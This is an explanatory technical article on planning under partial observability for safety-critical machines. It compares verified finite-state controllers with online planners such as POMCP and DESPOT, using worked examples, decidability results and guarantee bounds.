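# Precomputed Controllers and Online Sampling-Based Planners for Safety-Critical Decisions Under Partial Observability

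## Planning before deployment and planning at every step

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which a machine cannot see the full state of its surroundings. A rover with a noisy camera faces such a problem, as does an aircraft system that infers the position of other traffic from imperfect measurements. In offline synthesis, engineers use the model to compute a complete policy, a rule that gives the next action in every situation the model allows, and install it before the machine starts work. An online planner instead uses the model to search for the next action during execution, and searches again after every new observation.

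For safety-critical use, the main appeal of a precomputed policy is that engineers can inspect it in advance, whereas an online planner computes most of its decisions only as they are needed. The drawback of precomputing is that it requires computing actions for many situations that may never come up.

### States, observations and beliefs

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014), a survey that first appeared in 2008, defines a POMDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations Z and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. O(s′, a, z) is the probability that the sensors then report observation z, which the machine receives instead of the state itself. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

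All it has to go on is its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations, and a policy in the strict sense assigns an action to every possible history. Histories get longer at every step, so most methods work with the belief instead: the probability distribution over hidden states, given the history. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new one b′ after action a and observation z:

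b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then raises the probabilities of states that make the observation likely and lowers the rest, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. If the model is right, these probabilities contain everything in the history that helps in choosing an action.

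*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the belief update with a small example. A robot starts at the left end of the middle row of a grid four cells wide and three high. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Some cells are bad, and so is leaving the grid. The sensor reports only the colour of the current cell, and all four cells in the middle row are gray, so its readings don't change the belief as the robot moves along that row. After one move to the right, the belief is 0.9 on the second cell and 0.1 on the first. After three such moves, it is 0.729 on the fourth cell, 0.243 on the third, 0.027 on the second and 0.001 on the first.

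### A controller with four nodes

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, point out that the history grows without bound and the belief ranges over a continuum, so any controller with fixed memory has to discard some information. The usual choice is a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node, and two tables. For each pair of node and observation, one table gives the action and the other gives the next node.

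For the grid, Chakraborty and colleagues use a controller with four nodes. It sends the robot right three times, then up until the sensor reads blue, then down until it reads gray, and so on forever. Written out as tables, that is:

| Node | Sensor reads gray | Sensor reads blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | move right, go to node 1 | cannot occur |
| 1 | move right, go to node 2 | cannot occur |
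| 2 | move right, go to node 3 | cannot occur |
| 3 | move up, stay in node 3 | move down, stay in node 3 |

All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If they do, the robot ends up in the last cell of the middle row, directly below a blue cell, and later failed moves do no harm. If the move up fails, the sensor still reads gray and the controller repeats the action. If it succeeds, the sensor reads blue and the next action is down. The robot moves back and forth between these two safe cells for as long as it runs. With probability 0.271, at least one of the moves to the right fails. The node number still advances, so the robot turns upward in the wrong column.

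The controller uses its nodes to keep a count that the sensor does not provide. A controller with a single node would have to give the same action for every gray reading, and if that action is "right", the robot drives off the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that letting each node's action depend on the observation also saves memory. If each node had one fixed action, node 3 would have to be split in two and the controller would need five nodes for this grid.

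A controller with too few nodes can lose performance however well it is designed. Kutay and colleagues prove this for a tracking task in which a hidden position drifts around a ring of cells and the sensor sometimes reports the position and sometimes only the last displacement. In the version without sensor dropouts, the best controller with half as many nodes as cells loses exactly half the reward available at the displacement-only steps.

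A POMDP and a controller together form a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it. Each state of the chain pairs a model state with a controller node, so the grid's twelve cells and the controller's four nodes give 48 pairs. Model checking uses this chain to compute whether the model meets a formal requirement under that controller. A controller that passes is called a verified controller.

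### What an online planner does instead

An online planner stores a model or simulator of the environment and the current belief instead of such tables, and it builds a tree at each step. The root is the current belief, which branches into the possible actions. Each action branches into the possible observations, and each observation leads to the belief that would result. The planner assigns a rough estimate of future value, often computed offline, to the beliefs at the edge of the tree and passes values back up to the root. The machine then executes the best action at the root, receives a real observation and updates the belief. Some planners keep the part of the tree that is still relevant for the next step, while others build a new tree.

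Searching the whole tree takes a lot of computation. Ross and colleagues show that looking D steps ahead multiplies the error of the value estimates at the edge of the tree by at most γᴰ, where γ is the discount factor, but the work grows as (|A| × |Z|)ᴰ. With 13 actions, 2 observations and a discount factor of 0.95, searching five steps ahead creates nearly 12 million branches and guarantees only a 23 per cent reduction in error. Sampling-based planners such as POMCP and DESPOT reduce this work by following a limited number of simulated futures and leaving the rest of the tree unbuilt.

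Instead of a controller, many offline methods produce a set of vectors, each with one number per state and an action attached. The machine weights the numbers in each vector by its current belief, adds them up, and takes the action of the vector with the highest total. It therefore has to keep updating its belief while it runs, whereas a finite-state controller needs no belief during execution.

### Objectives

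Which action is best depends on the objective, and planners and verification tools have tended to use different objectives. In the table, γ lies between 0 and 1, and α is a probability that the engineer chooses.

| Objective | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) |
| Threshold safety | Pr(never entering a bad state) > α |
| Reach-avoid | Pr(reaching the goal without first entering a bad state) > α |
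| Almost-sure safety | Pr(never entering a bad state) = 1 |
| Almost-sure reach-avoid | Pr(entering a bad state) = 0 and Pr(reaching the goal) = 1 |

The grid controller satisfies threshold safety for α = 0.7. It is not almost-surely safe from the starting cell, but it would be if the robot began in node 3 at the right-hand end of the row.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) formally defines the almost-sure reach-avoid objective, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies it to online planning. Whether a policy can achieve this objective depends only on the support of the belief, which is the set of states that are possible, so a bad outcome with probability one in a million counts the same as one with probability one half. *Revelations* (2024) proves that if policies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close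 to 1, some policy attains exactly 1, but that this can fail for reaching a goal.

### How a good average hides a disaster

Most online planners maximise average discounted reward, so they can choose a plan that has a small chance of catastrophe. For example, a vehicle might believe that a road is 99 per cent likely to be clear and 1 per cent likely to be blocked. Going ahead earns 12 if the road is clear and loses 100 if it is blocked, for an average of 10.88. A detour always earns 10, so a reward-maximising planner goes ahead. If the vehicle faces this choice a hundred times, with independent odds each time, its probability of avoiding a crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

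An engineer can change the decision by raising the crash penalty above 188. But that number applies only to this belief and these rewards, whereas a safety threshold sets the tolerated probability directly. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) keeps the planner but changes its cost, scoring each action by its average over the worst fraction of the belief. With that fraction set at 5 per cent, going ahead scores −10.4 in the example and the detour still scores 10. This makes the planner more careful, but it does not bound the probability of ever entering a bad state, and threshold safety requires that bound.

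Discounting also distorts the safety objective. Chakraborty and colleagues translate safety into reward by assigning −1 to bad states and 0 to all others. No exact translation exists, but they show that the expected reward approaches the safety probability minus one as the discount factor approaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, which they use in their experiments, a disaster fifty steps away carries less than 8 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. They acknowledge that problems with longer horizons may be more sensitive to the choice of discount factor.

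### QMDP and the price of information

Solving a POMDP is so hard that many systems use a shortcut called QMDP, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995. It starts from V(s), the value that an ideal policy would achieve if the machine could see the state, and scores actions as follows:

score(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The formula accounts for present uncertainty through the current belief, but from the next step on it uses V(s′), as if the state were then known. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes this as uncertainty that "will magically disappear after the next action". The formula doesn't include the observation function O. It assumes the same perfect knowledge after every action, so it assigns no extra value to an action that actually provides information.

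Giving the vehicle two more options shows the consequence. It can wait, which has a reward of 0 and reveals nothing, or look, which has a reward of −0.2 and reveals whether the road is clear. With a discount factor of 0.95, the true value of looking first is 11.18, higher than the 10.88 for going ahead. QMDP also scores looking at 11.18, but it scores waiting at 11.38, because waiting has no penalty and the formula assumes the vehicle will learn whether the road is clear anyway. The vehicle therefore waits, and since it learns nothing, its belief stays the same and it keeps waiting at every later step.

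*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls QMDP policies inherently suboptimal for this reason. The QMDP value is still useful because it takes little computation and never falls below the true optimal value. It can therefore serve as an upper bound in a tree search, which is how Ross and colleagues use it in most of their experiments.

### The trade-off as Ross and colleagues framed it

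When the survey appeared, offline methods often needed more than an hour for large problems, and a small change in the environment's dynamics could require hours or days of recomputation. Online planning avoided most of that work by considering only situations reachable from the current belief. However, it was limited by the time available to plan each action, which Ross and colleagues put at 0.1 to 1 second for robot navigation.

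Their experiments on RockSample, in which a simulated rover must collect valuable rocks and leave worthless ones, show how much online search could improve on an offline policy. In a version with 12,545 states, point-based value iteration, an offline method, ran for about 40 minutes and produced a policy with an average return of 5.93. A policy of always driving east scored 7.35, and its value took four seconds to compute. An online search with one second per action scored 20.75 when it started from the drive-east estimate. It scored 21.37 when it started from the 40-minute result, so the long offline computation added little.

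Offline preparation helped much more when time was short. In a version with 102,401 states, better offline estimates made a very large difference when the planner had less than one second per action, and almost none when it had longer. Ross and colleagues give the same sub-second range for robots, which weakens any case for dropping preparation altogether, and they concluded that offline and online planning should be combined. The tests measured average reward on the hardware of the time, with no safety requirement.

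*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) still describes large POMDPs as problems solved mostly by online methods. It presents precomputed policies as preferable where time or energy is scarce, partly because users can analyse and validate them before running them, but identifies scale as the obstacle to computing them.

Average reward is too narrow a measure for safety-critical use, where four other quantities matter more. The first is the guarantee, meaning what an engineer can prove about the objective before deployment, and in which model. The second is failure during execution. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that an online planner may discover in the middle of a run that no solution exists, which is called replanning failure here, whereas an engineer who synthesises a controller finds this out before the machine moves. The third is decision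 latency, the time between receiving an observation and issuing an action. A finite-state controller only has to look up a table entry and change node, while an online planner takes as long as its search does. The fourth is preparation, the computation needed before the machine can start and again each time the model changes, and if synthesis never finishes, there is no controller to deploy.

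## Theory: what can be proved about a controller computed in advance

Engineers who compute a controller before deployment have to find one that meets the requirement and then check that it does. Checking is easy by the standards of computer science. Finding one ranges from hard to impossible, depending on the question:

| Question about a given model | Can an algorithm always answer it? | Worst-case difficulty |
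|---|---|---|
| Does this particular controller meet the threshold? | Yes | polynomial time |
| Does any controller with k nodes meet it? | Yes | NP-hard |
| Can any policy meet it over a fixed number of steps? | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Is almost-sure safety or almost-sure reach-avoid possible? | Yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can any policy meet a safety threshold with no time limit? | No | undecidable, but algorithms can approximate the best probability |
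| Can any policy meet a reach-avoid threshold with no time limit? | No | undecidable, even approximately |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can correctly answer every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

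### Thresholds with no time limit

Chakraborty and colleagues start from the fact that threshold safety is undecidable in general, a result they credit to Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999). No tool can, for every model, either return a controller or correctly report that none exists, though tools can still solve many individual models. If a tool has run for a week without success, its user can't tell whether it will eventually find a controller.

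For pure safety, this obstacle is more limited. An algorithm can compute the highest probability of staying safe for n steps. This is an upper bound on the best probability of staying safe forever, and it falls towards that optimum as n grows. Another program can check finite-state controllers one after another, and the best result so far is a lower bound that rises towards the optimum. If the optimum is 0.95 and the requirement is 0.99, the upper bound eventually drops below 0.99, which proves that no policy is good enough. Both programs run forever only if the optimum exactly equals the required probability. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists the best safety probability as something algorithms can approximate in every POMDP, though the approximation may still take too long to be useful.

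This workaround isn't available for reach-avoid objectives. The probability that a plan reaches the goal within n steps is a lower bound on the probability that it ever does, but a machine that hasn't arrived after n steps may still arrive later, so short runs give no useful upper bound. As Fijalkow and colleagues recount, no algorithm can always distinguish models in which some policy reaches the goal with probability above 2/3 from models in which every policy stays below 1/3. If an engineer's best controller succeeds 30 per cent of the time, it may therefore be close to the optimum or very far from it. This matters in practice because safety alone is often trivial to achieve, as when a rover can stay perfectly safe by never moving.

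### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

One option is to limit the number of steps, though the guarantee then covers only those steps. Deciding whether a policy can collect a given total reward in a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take too long. A one-hour mission with one decision per second has 3,600 steps, and with two possible observations per step, there are 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible observation sequences.

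*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that the finite-horizon problem stays decidable even if the environment may choose the model's probabilities from a range. It also shows that algorithms can approximate the optimum for discounted rewards without a time limit by cutting off the run after N steps. The cut-off changes the return by at most γᴺ × max|r| ÷ (1 − γ), where max|r| is the size of the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards no larger than 1, 200 steps keep the error below 0.001. Undiscounted safety has no such cut-off, because a crash at step 10,000 counts as much as a crash at step 1.

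Another option is to require that the controller meet its objective with probability 1. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, completed the proof that almost-sure safety and almost-sure reachability are EXPTIME-complete. Reach-avoid reduces to reachability if the model makes bad states inescapable. These problems are decidable because only the support of the belief matters, and a finite model has finitely many supports. A model with 12 states has at most 4,095 supports, but one with 154 states can have about 2 × 10⁴⁶. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that exponential memory is sufficient for these objectives and necessary for some models.

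Some objectives are undecidable even when the policy only has to meet them almost surely, such as getting the machine to stay in a given region from some point on. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives an exponential-time algorithm for this and many other long-run objectives by considering only finite-memory policies. It proves that if any such policy works, then one with at most 2^(3d|S|) memory states does, where |S| is the number of states and d is the number of priority levels in the requirement. For 12 states and two levels, the bound is 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹.

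Many synthesis tools instead fix the size of the controller, which leaves a finite number of ways to fill in its tables. *My Brain is Full* (2013) studies this approach as "free finite memory policies". The four-node grid controller needs eight table entries, one for each node and each of the colours gray and blue. Each entry combines one of four directions with one of four next nodes, so it has 16 possible values, and there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible controllers. The tool in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) avoids trying candidates one by one. It fixes some of the choices and computes the best value that any completion could achieve, even one that ignores the remaining restrictions. If that value is too low, the tool discards all the completions at once. It can also prove that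 no policy of a given form and size works, but a slightly larger policy still might.

Some POMDPs are easier to solve because their actions and sensors have no randomness, so all the uncertainty lies in the starting state. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (Schutz, You and colleagues, 2025) studies these models. A model with |S| states has at most (1 + |S|)^|S| reachable beliefs. The problem is therefore finite, but it can still be large, since the bound for 12 states is about 23 trillion.

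Fijalkow and colleagues show that the reachability probability can also be approximated for a wider class of models, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once the machine's state is known in such a model, every later state can be computed from the actions and observations. The grid robot is not in this class, because a gray reading doesn't show whether its last move succeeded.

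### Why finite memory is enough for a safety threshold

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that exceeding a safety threshold never requires unlimited memory. If any policy keeps the machine safe with probability above α, some finite-state controller does too, without randomising its actions.

The proof begins with W, the set of beliefs from which some policy is certain to stay safe. If a machine can enter a bad state, it can do so in finitely many steps, so the probability of entering one is positive. A policy is therefore certain to stay safe exactly when no possible sequence of events leads to a bad state, which means it must be safe even if an opponent chooses the random outcomes. Known results on games with hidden information then show that a single finite-memory policy is safe from every belief in W.

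The next step of the proof is to argue that, under any policy σ that stays safe forever with probability above α, a run can stay safe forever only if its belief enters W at some point. The probability of entering W is therefore also above α. The probability of entering W within d steps rises towards this value as d grows, so it exceeds α at some finite d.

The finite-memory policy copies σ for up to d steps. If the belief enters W during that time, the policy switches to the one that is certain to be safe. Otherwise, it can take any actions after step d. It needs to distinguish only histories of up to d steps, of which there are finitely many.

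The middle step has a gap, because a run can stay safe forever without its belief entering W. In an example that Chatterjee and colleagues built for a related purpose, a machine starts by moving to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the sensor can't distinguish the two. State 2 is safe forever. In state 1, the machine has a 50 per cent chance at each step of falling into a bad state, which the sensor would detect. After ten safe steps, the belief in state 1 is about one in a thousand. It never reaches zero, so safety is never certain and the belief never enters W, yet the machine has a 50 per cent chance of staying safe forever.

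A small change repairs the proof. The new policy switches as soon as the belief puts a weight close enough to 1 on states from which a single policy is certain to be safe. On runs that stay safe, the belief eventually reaches this point, because otherwise the machine would repeatedly face a risk of at least some fixed size and would almost surely enter a bad state. The remaining weight lowers the safety probability slightly, but d and the switching point can be chosen to keep that probability above α.

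The grid controller has the same structure. It switches to node 3 after three moves, when the belief assigns probability 0.729 to a cell from which node 3 is certain to be safe. This guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.729, whatever happens in the other columns.

The theorem doesn't specify how much memory a controller needs. The depth d depends on σ, which is unknown at the outset, and with four possible observations per step there are already more than a trillion observation sequences of length 20. No general formula can give a maximum number of nodes for every model and threshold, because an algorithm could then check all controllers up to that size and decide threshold safety, which no algorithm can do. Failing to find a suitable controller with up to 50 nodes therefore doesn't prove that one with 51 nodes would fail.

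*Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) proves that in every POMDP, finite-memory policies can also get arbitrarily close to the best average reward per step over an unlimited run.

### Checking a controller

To check a controller, a model checker solves a set of equations for the Markov chain of state and node pairs. Let x(s, n) be the probability of ever entering a bad state when the machine is in state s and the controller is in node n. If the controller's tables give action a and next node n′ for this node and the observation in state s, then:

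x(s, n) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) x(s′, n′)

The value of x is 1 for bad states and 0 for pairs from which no path leads to a bad state. For the start of the grid, the equation reads:

x(cell 1, node 0) = 0.9 × x(cell 2, node 1) + 0.1 × x(cell 1, node 1)

Each pair has one such equation, and all of them are linear, so standard methods solve them in polynomial time. The equations don't involve the belief. The checker has the whole model, so it can work with the hidden states directly, even though the controller will receive only the observations.

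One of the models that Chakraborty and colleagues use has 154 states and 4 observations. In it, a robot has to move right 50 times and then go down, and it has to count its steps because it can't tell the cells apart. Their controller for this task has 53 nodes, so the chain has at most 154 × 53 = 8,162 states. Solving 8,162 linear equations by textbook elimination takes about 180 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds or minutes. Most of the coefficients are zero, because a move can only lead to a few cells, and model checkers use this to finish much sooner.

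The check also doesn't depend on where the controller came from. A synthesis tool can use sampling, guesswork or a neural network to propose a controller, because the guarantee comes entirely from the final check. However, the guarantee is about the model, so it may not hold in the real system if the model is wrong.

### Running a controller

A precomputed controller needs only two table lookups per observation. The time they take doesn't depend on the number of states in the model or on how long the controller has been running, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues describe the update as constant-time.

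Updating a belief takes more work. With 154 states, the sums in Bayes' rule alone take up to 154² = 23,716 multiplications, though programs that skip impossible transitions need far fewer. In the deterministic models of Schutz and colleagues, each state has only one successor, so the program moves each possible state forward and removes those that contradict the observation. In an online planner, the search for an action usually takes longer than the belief update.

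The comparison leaves out the time perception takes. A table needs an input such as "gray", so a robot with a camera first has to turn an image into that word. If a vision program takes 30 milliseconds to do this, the robot can't react faster than that, even with a table lookup. A planner needs the same processed input, so perception adds to the reaction time of both and shrinks the controller's relative advantage.

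Memory is rarely a problem for a controller of this size. With 53 nodes and 4 observations, each table has 212 entries, so at one byte per entry the two tables take up 424 bytes. As it runs, the controller updates only its current node, which fits into six bits. A belief over 154 states takes 154 numbers, and updating it also requires the transition and observation probabilities. However, the controller's tables grow with the number of possible observations. If the sensor could return a million readings, each table would need 53 million entries, so designers have to group the readings into fewer categories. For models in which almost-sure safety requires exponential memory, the tables can become too large to store, even though each step still takes only two lookups.

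### What limited memory costs

If the best controller is too large to find or to store, the engineer needs to know how much a smaller one would lose. Kutay and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this loss for discounted reward. They consider a controller with B bits of memory, which means at most 2ᴮ nodes, and a situation E at step t in which the belief falls into one of N cases, each requiring a different action. Any wrong action costs at least η. Since B bits of memory can carry at most B bits of information, their theorem implies:

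loss ≥ γᵗ × η × Pr(E) × (H − B − 1) ÷ log₂ N

Here H is the uncertainty, in bits, about which case applies after the controller sees the current observation. If the observation identifies the case, H is zero and the bound does not constrain the controller. If 1,024 cases remain equally likely, H is 10, and a controller with 16 nodes must choose wrongly at least half the time.

The bound is often too weak to be useful, partly because of the −1. In the tracking task described earlier, where a hidden position drifts around a ring, a ring of 16 cells and a controller with 8 nodes give 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so the formula doesn't rule out a controller that loses nothing. Kutay and colleagues get an exact answer for this task by counting how many positions the nodes can distinguish. If the sensor never drops out and the number of nodes divides the number of cells K, the smallest possible loss is:

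γ(1 − q) ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ ÷ K)

where q is the probability that the sensor reports the position itself. With q = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the best possible total is 20. On a ring of 16 cells, 16 nodes lose nothing, 8 nodes lose 4.75 and 4 nodes lose 7.125.

What a controller stores can matter as much as how much it stores. Kutay and colleagues prove this with a task in which a sensor gives a noisy reading of a hidden label, 0 or 1, at every step until a new label replaces it. The controller also sees how long the current label has been in place. The best policy only needs to count the 1s since the label was last replaced, which takes eight nodes, or three bits, if a label lasts at most seven steps. A controller that uses three bits to store the last three readings does worse. It can't distinguish 0000001 from 1110001, because both end in 0001, although the best guess is 0 for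 the first sequence and 1 for the second.

Kutay and colleagues also give an upper bound on the loss for controllers whose nodes represent typical beliefs. When an observation arrives, their method mixes the stored belief with a fixed distribution before applying Bayes' rule, which limits how much a small error in the stored belief can grow. The bound requires the discount factor times an error-growth constant to be less than 1. In their experiments, the fixed distribution has a weight of 0.02, which makes the constant at least 98. The bound would then require a discount factor of about 0.01 or less, which is too small for long tasks.

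Their experiments suggest that the actual loss varies widely. On five of eleven small benchmarks, controllers with 4 to 16 nodes matched, to two decimal places, the average reward of a planner that used the full belief. On another, a 16-node controller averaged 0.60, compared with 2.08 for the full-belief planner. These results are for reward and don't translate directly into a loss of safety probability.

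Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, study requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always avoid the trap and keep returning to the charger". They prove no bound on how much limited memory lowers the probability of success, but they give an example of the effect. A machine must avoid two bad states and visit one of two target states again and again. Its first two states look the same, but it has to go right in one and down in the other. A deterministic controller with a single node can't do that, so it never succeeds, while a policy based on the belief succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

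Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a larger controller might also succeed. A second node would be enough to get past the first two states, since the controller would only have to remember that it had already moved right. But they object that designers can't compute in general how many nodes a task requires, citing the same work by Madani, Hanks and Condon. Their own method avoids choosing a number of nodes by planning online with the belief. It searches for a set of states from which a single policy is certain to meet the requirement, and uses the probability that the belief assigns to that set as a proven lower bound on the probability of success. In the example, this bound is 0.8, and the machine can switch to that policy as soon as its belief reaches this point.

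## Theory: what can be proved about planning by sampling

An online planner never produces the finished controller that a model checker needs. Theorems about online planners therefore describe how good a single search from the current belief is, usually measured by expected reward. Much of the theory concerns two planners, POMCP and DESPOT.

### POMCP step by step

Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP in 2010. It represents the belief by a collection of particles, each of which is one possible state, so likely states appear more often in the collection. It also needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The search tree has a node for each history h explored so far, with a visit count N(h) and an average return V(h). A single simulation works like this:

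1. Draw a state at random from the particles.
2. At each history h already in the tree, choose the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c × √(ln N(h) ÷ N(ha)), where ha stands for h followed by a. Run the simulator for one step and follow the branch for the observation it returns.
3. On reaching a history outside the tree, add one node for it.
4. Finish the run from there with a simple rollout policy, such as random actions, until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
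5. Go back along the path, add one to each visit count and update each average with the return from that point on.

The formula in step 2 is an upper confidence bound, which is the average return so far plus a bonus that is larger for actions the search has tried less often. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a node. Action A has an average of 5 after 80 tries, and action B has an average of 4 after 20. With c = 5, A scores 5 + 1.20 = 6.20 and B scores 4 + 2.40 = 6.40, so the next simulation tries B.

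When time runs out, the machine executes the action with the highest average, ignoring the bonus. It then receives a real observation, and the node for that action and observation becomes the new root. The program deletes the rest of the tree. The simulated states that passed through the new root serve as the new belief, so the same simulations are used both to choose the action and to update the belief.

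If few simulations produced the real observation, few particles remain. Silver and Veness therefore add new particles by altering existing ones. In their version of Battleship, for example, they swap the positions of two ships and keep the result if it is legal.

### DESPOT and its fixed scenarios

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that fixes all random outcomes before the search begins. A scenario consists of a starting state, drawn from the belief, and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step. In the grid example, a move succeeds if the number for that step is at most 0.9. With the numbers 0.35, 0.97 and 0.12, the robot's first and third moves succeed and its second fails, whichever directions it tries.

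The planner draws K scenarios, 500 in most of the experiments, and builds a tree that includes every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. A full tree of depth D has on the order of (|A| × |Z|)ᴰ nodes, and this sparse tree has on the order of |A|ᴰ × K. With 4 actions, 10 observations and a depth of 5, the full tree has about 100 million nodes and the sparse tree has about 500,000.

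Even the sparse tree is usually too large to build completely, so the program expands it piece by piece. For each node, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best score any plan can achieve in the scenarios. The lower bound starts as the average return of a simple default policy, such as always driving east. The upper bound can come from solving an easier problem in which the state is known.

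In each round, the program starts at the root and follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. It expands the node at the end of this path and updates the bounds along the path back to the root. When the gap at the root is small enough, or time runs out, the machine executes the action with the best lower bound.

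### Why huge state spaces are manageable

Neither planner lists all the states. Silver and Veness tested POMCP on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player can't see the whole maze. No computer could store a probability for each state, but a simulator only has to hold one state at a time. The accuracy of an average over independent simulations depends on how many there are and how much their results vary. The number of states hardly matters, just as an opinion poll's accuracy hardly depends on the size of the country. POMCP could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

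A large number of possible observations causes more trouble. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) explains why both planners fail to find optimal policies when observations are continuous, as with an exact distance reading. Two simulations then almost never produce the same observation, so each branch of the tree contains a single particle. Planning from a single particle treats the state as known, which is the mistake QMDP makes.

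The usual remedy is to give each particle a weight and multiply it by the probability of the observation in that particle's state. Suppose the vehicle's road is clear in 99 of 100 particles and blocked in one, and a sensor reports an obstacle with probability 0.9 if the road is blocked and 0.05 if it is clear. After the sensor reports an obstacle, the blocked particle has weight 0.9 and the others have a total weight of 4.95. The estimated probability of a blocked road rises from 1 to about 15 per cent, and no particle is lost. Weighting requires a formula for the observation probabilities, whereas POMCP only needs a simulator.

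### What the guarantees cover

Researchers have proved three kinds of guarantees for planners like these: convergence in the limit, bounds that hold with high probability after a finite amount of computation, and bounds that hold with certainty. All the guarantees in the table are about expected reward.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | When it holds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of POMCP | error in the estimated value | as the number of simulations goes to infinity | no practical limit on planning time |
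| DESPOT bound | shortfall compared with a good small policy | with a chosen probability, after K scenarios | more scenarios for larger policies |
| Particle-belief bound | error from replacing the belief with C particles | with high probability, if C is large enough | C times the work per simulated step |
| Deterministic bounds | interval containing the optimal value | always, whenever the search stops | exact probabilities, and a search that covers most outcomes |

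### Convergence in the limit

Silver and Veness prove that, for a suitable exploration constant c, POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. They treat each history as a state of a fully observable process and apply a 2006 analysis of UCT, the search rule that POMCP adapts. The proof assumes an exact belief, but in practice POMCP approximates it with particles.

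The average error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, where N is the number of visits, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, which can be enormous. Ye and colleagues cite a result by Coquelin and Munos that UCT's worst-case running time grows like a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(… exp(1) …)).

They also built a small example in which this weakness matters. A person starts near one end of a dark bridge with ten positions and has to cross it. Each step has a penalty of 1, and calling for rescue at position x has a penalty of 20 + x. The best plan is to keep walking, for an average return of −7.40. POMCP, with one second per decision, scored −20. Its rollout policy called for rescue immediately, and the rescue penalty grows with the distance walked, so walking forward looked bad in the simulations. DESPOT used the same default policy but found the best plan because its upper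 bounds kept it searching further along the bridge.

### Probabilistic bounds after finite work

For DESPOT, Ye and colleagues prove a bound that applies after a finite number of scenarios. With probability at least 1 − τ, every policy π from the tree satisfies:

V(π) ≥ (1 − κ) ÷ (1 + κ) × V̂(π) − Rmax ÷ ((1 + κ)(1 − γ)) × (ln(4/τ) + |π| × ln(K D |A| |Z|)) ÷ (κK)

Here V(π) is the true value of the policy, V̂(π) is its average return in the scenarios and |π| is its number of decision nodes. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and κ is any number between 0 and 1. The number of states doesn't appear, and the numbers of actions and observations appear only inside a logarithm. A second theorem shows that the planner does nearly as well as any given policy if K is large enough for that policy's size. In the worst case, K may have to be exponentially large.

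The bound is loose at the sample sizes that planners use. Suppose a problem has 4 actions, 4 observations, a depth of 90 and a discount factor of 0.95, and the policy has ten decision nodes. At 95 per cent confidence with 500 scenarios, the right-hand side is negative for every κ, even if the policy earns the maximum reward in every scenario. Rewards can't be negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. With 10,000 scenarios, it guarantees about 66 per cent of the maximum. DESPOT's good results with 500 scenarios are therefore experimental findings that don't follow from this theorem.

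The size of the policy matters because the planner chooses its plan after seeing the scenarios. If an engineer fixes a plan first and then runs 500 independent simulations without a crash, the crash probability over the simulated period is below 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A planner instead searches for a plan that avoids crashes in the scenarios it has seen, and the plan it finds may have avoided them only by chance. The counting formula in Ye and colleagues' proof gives up to about 10²⁰ plans with ten decision nodes in this example. Allowing for all of them raises the upper limit on the crash probability from 0.6 to about 10 per cent.

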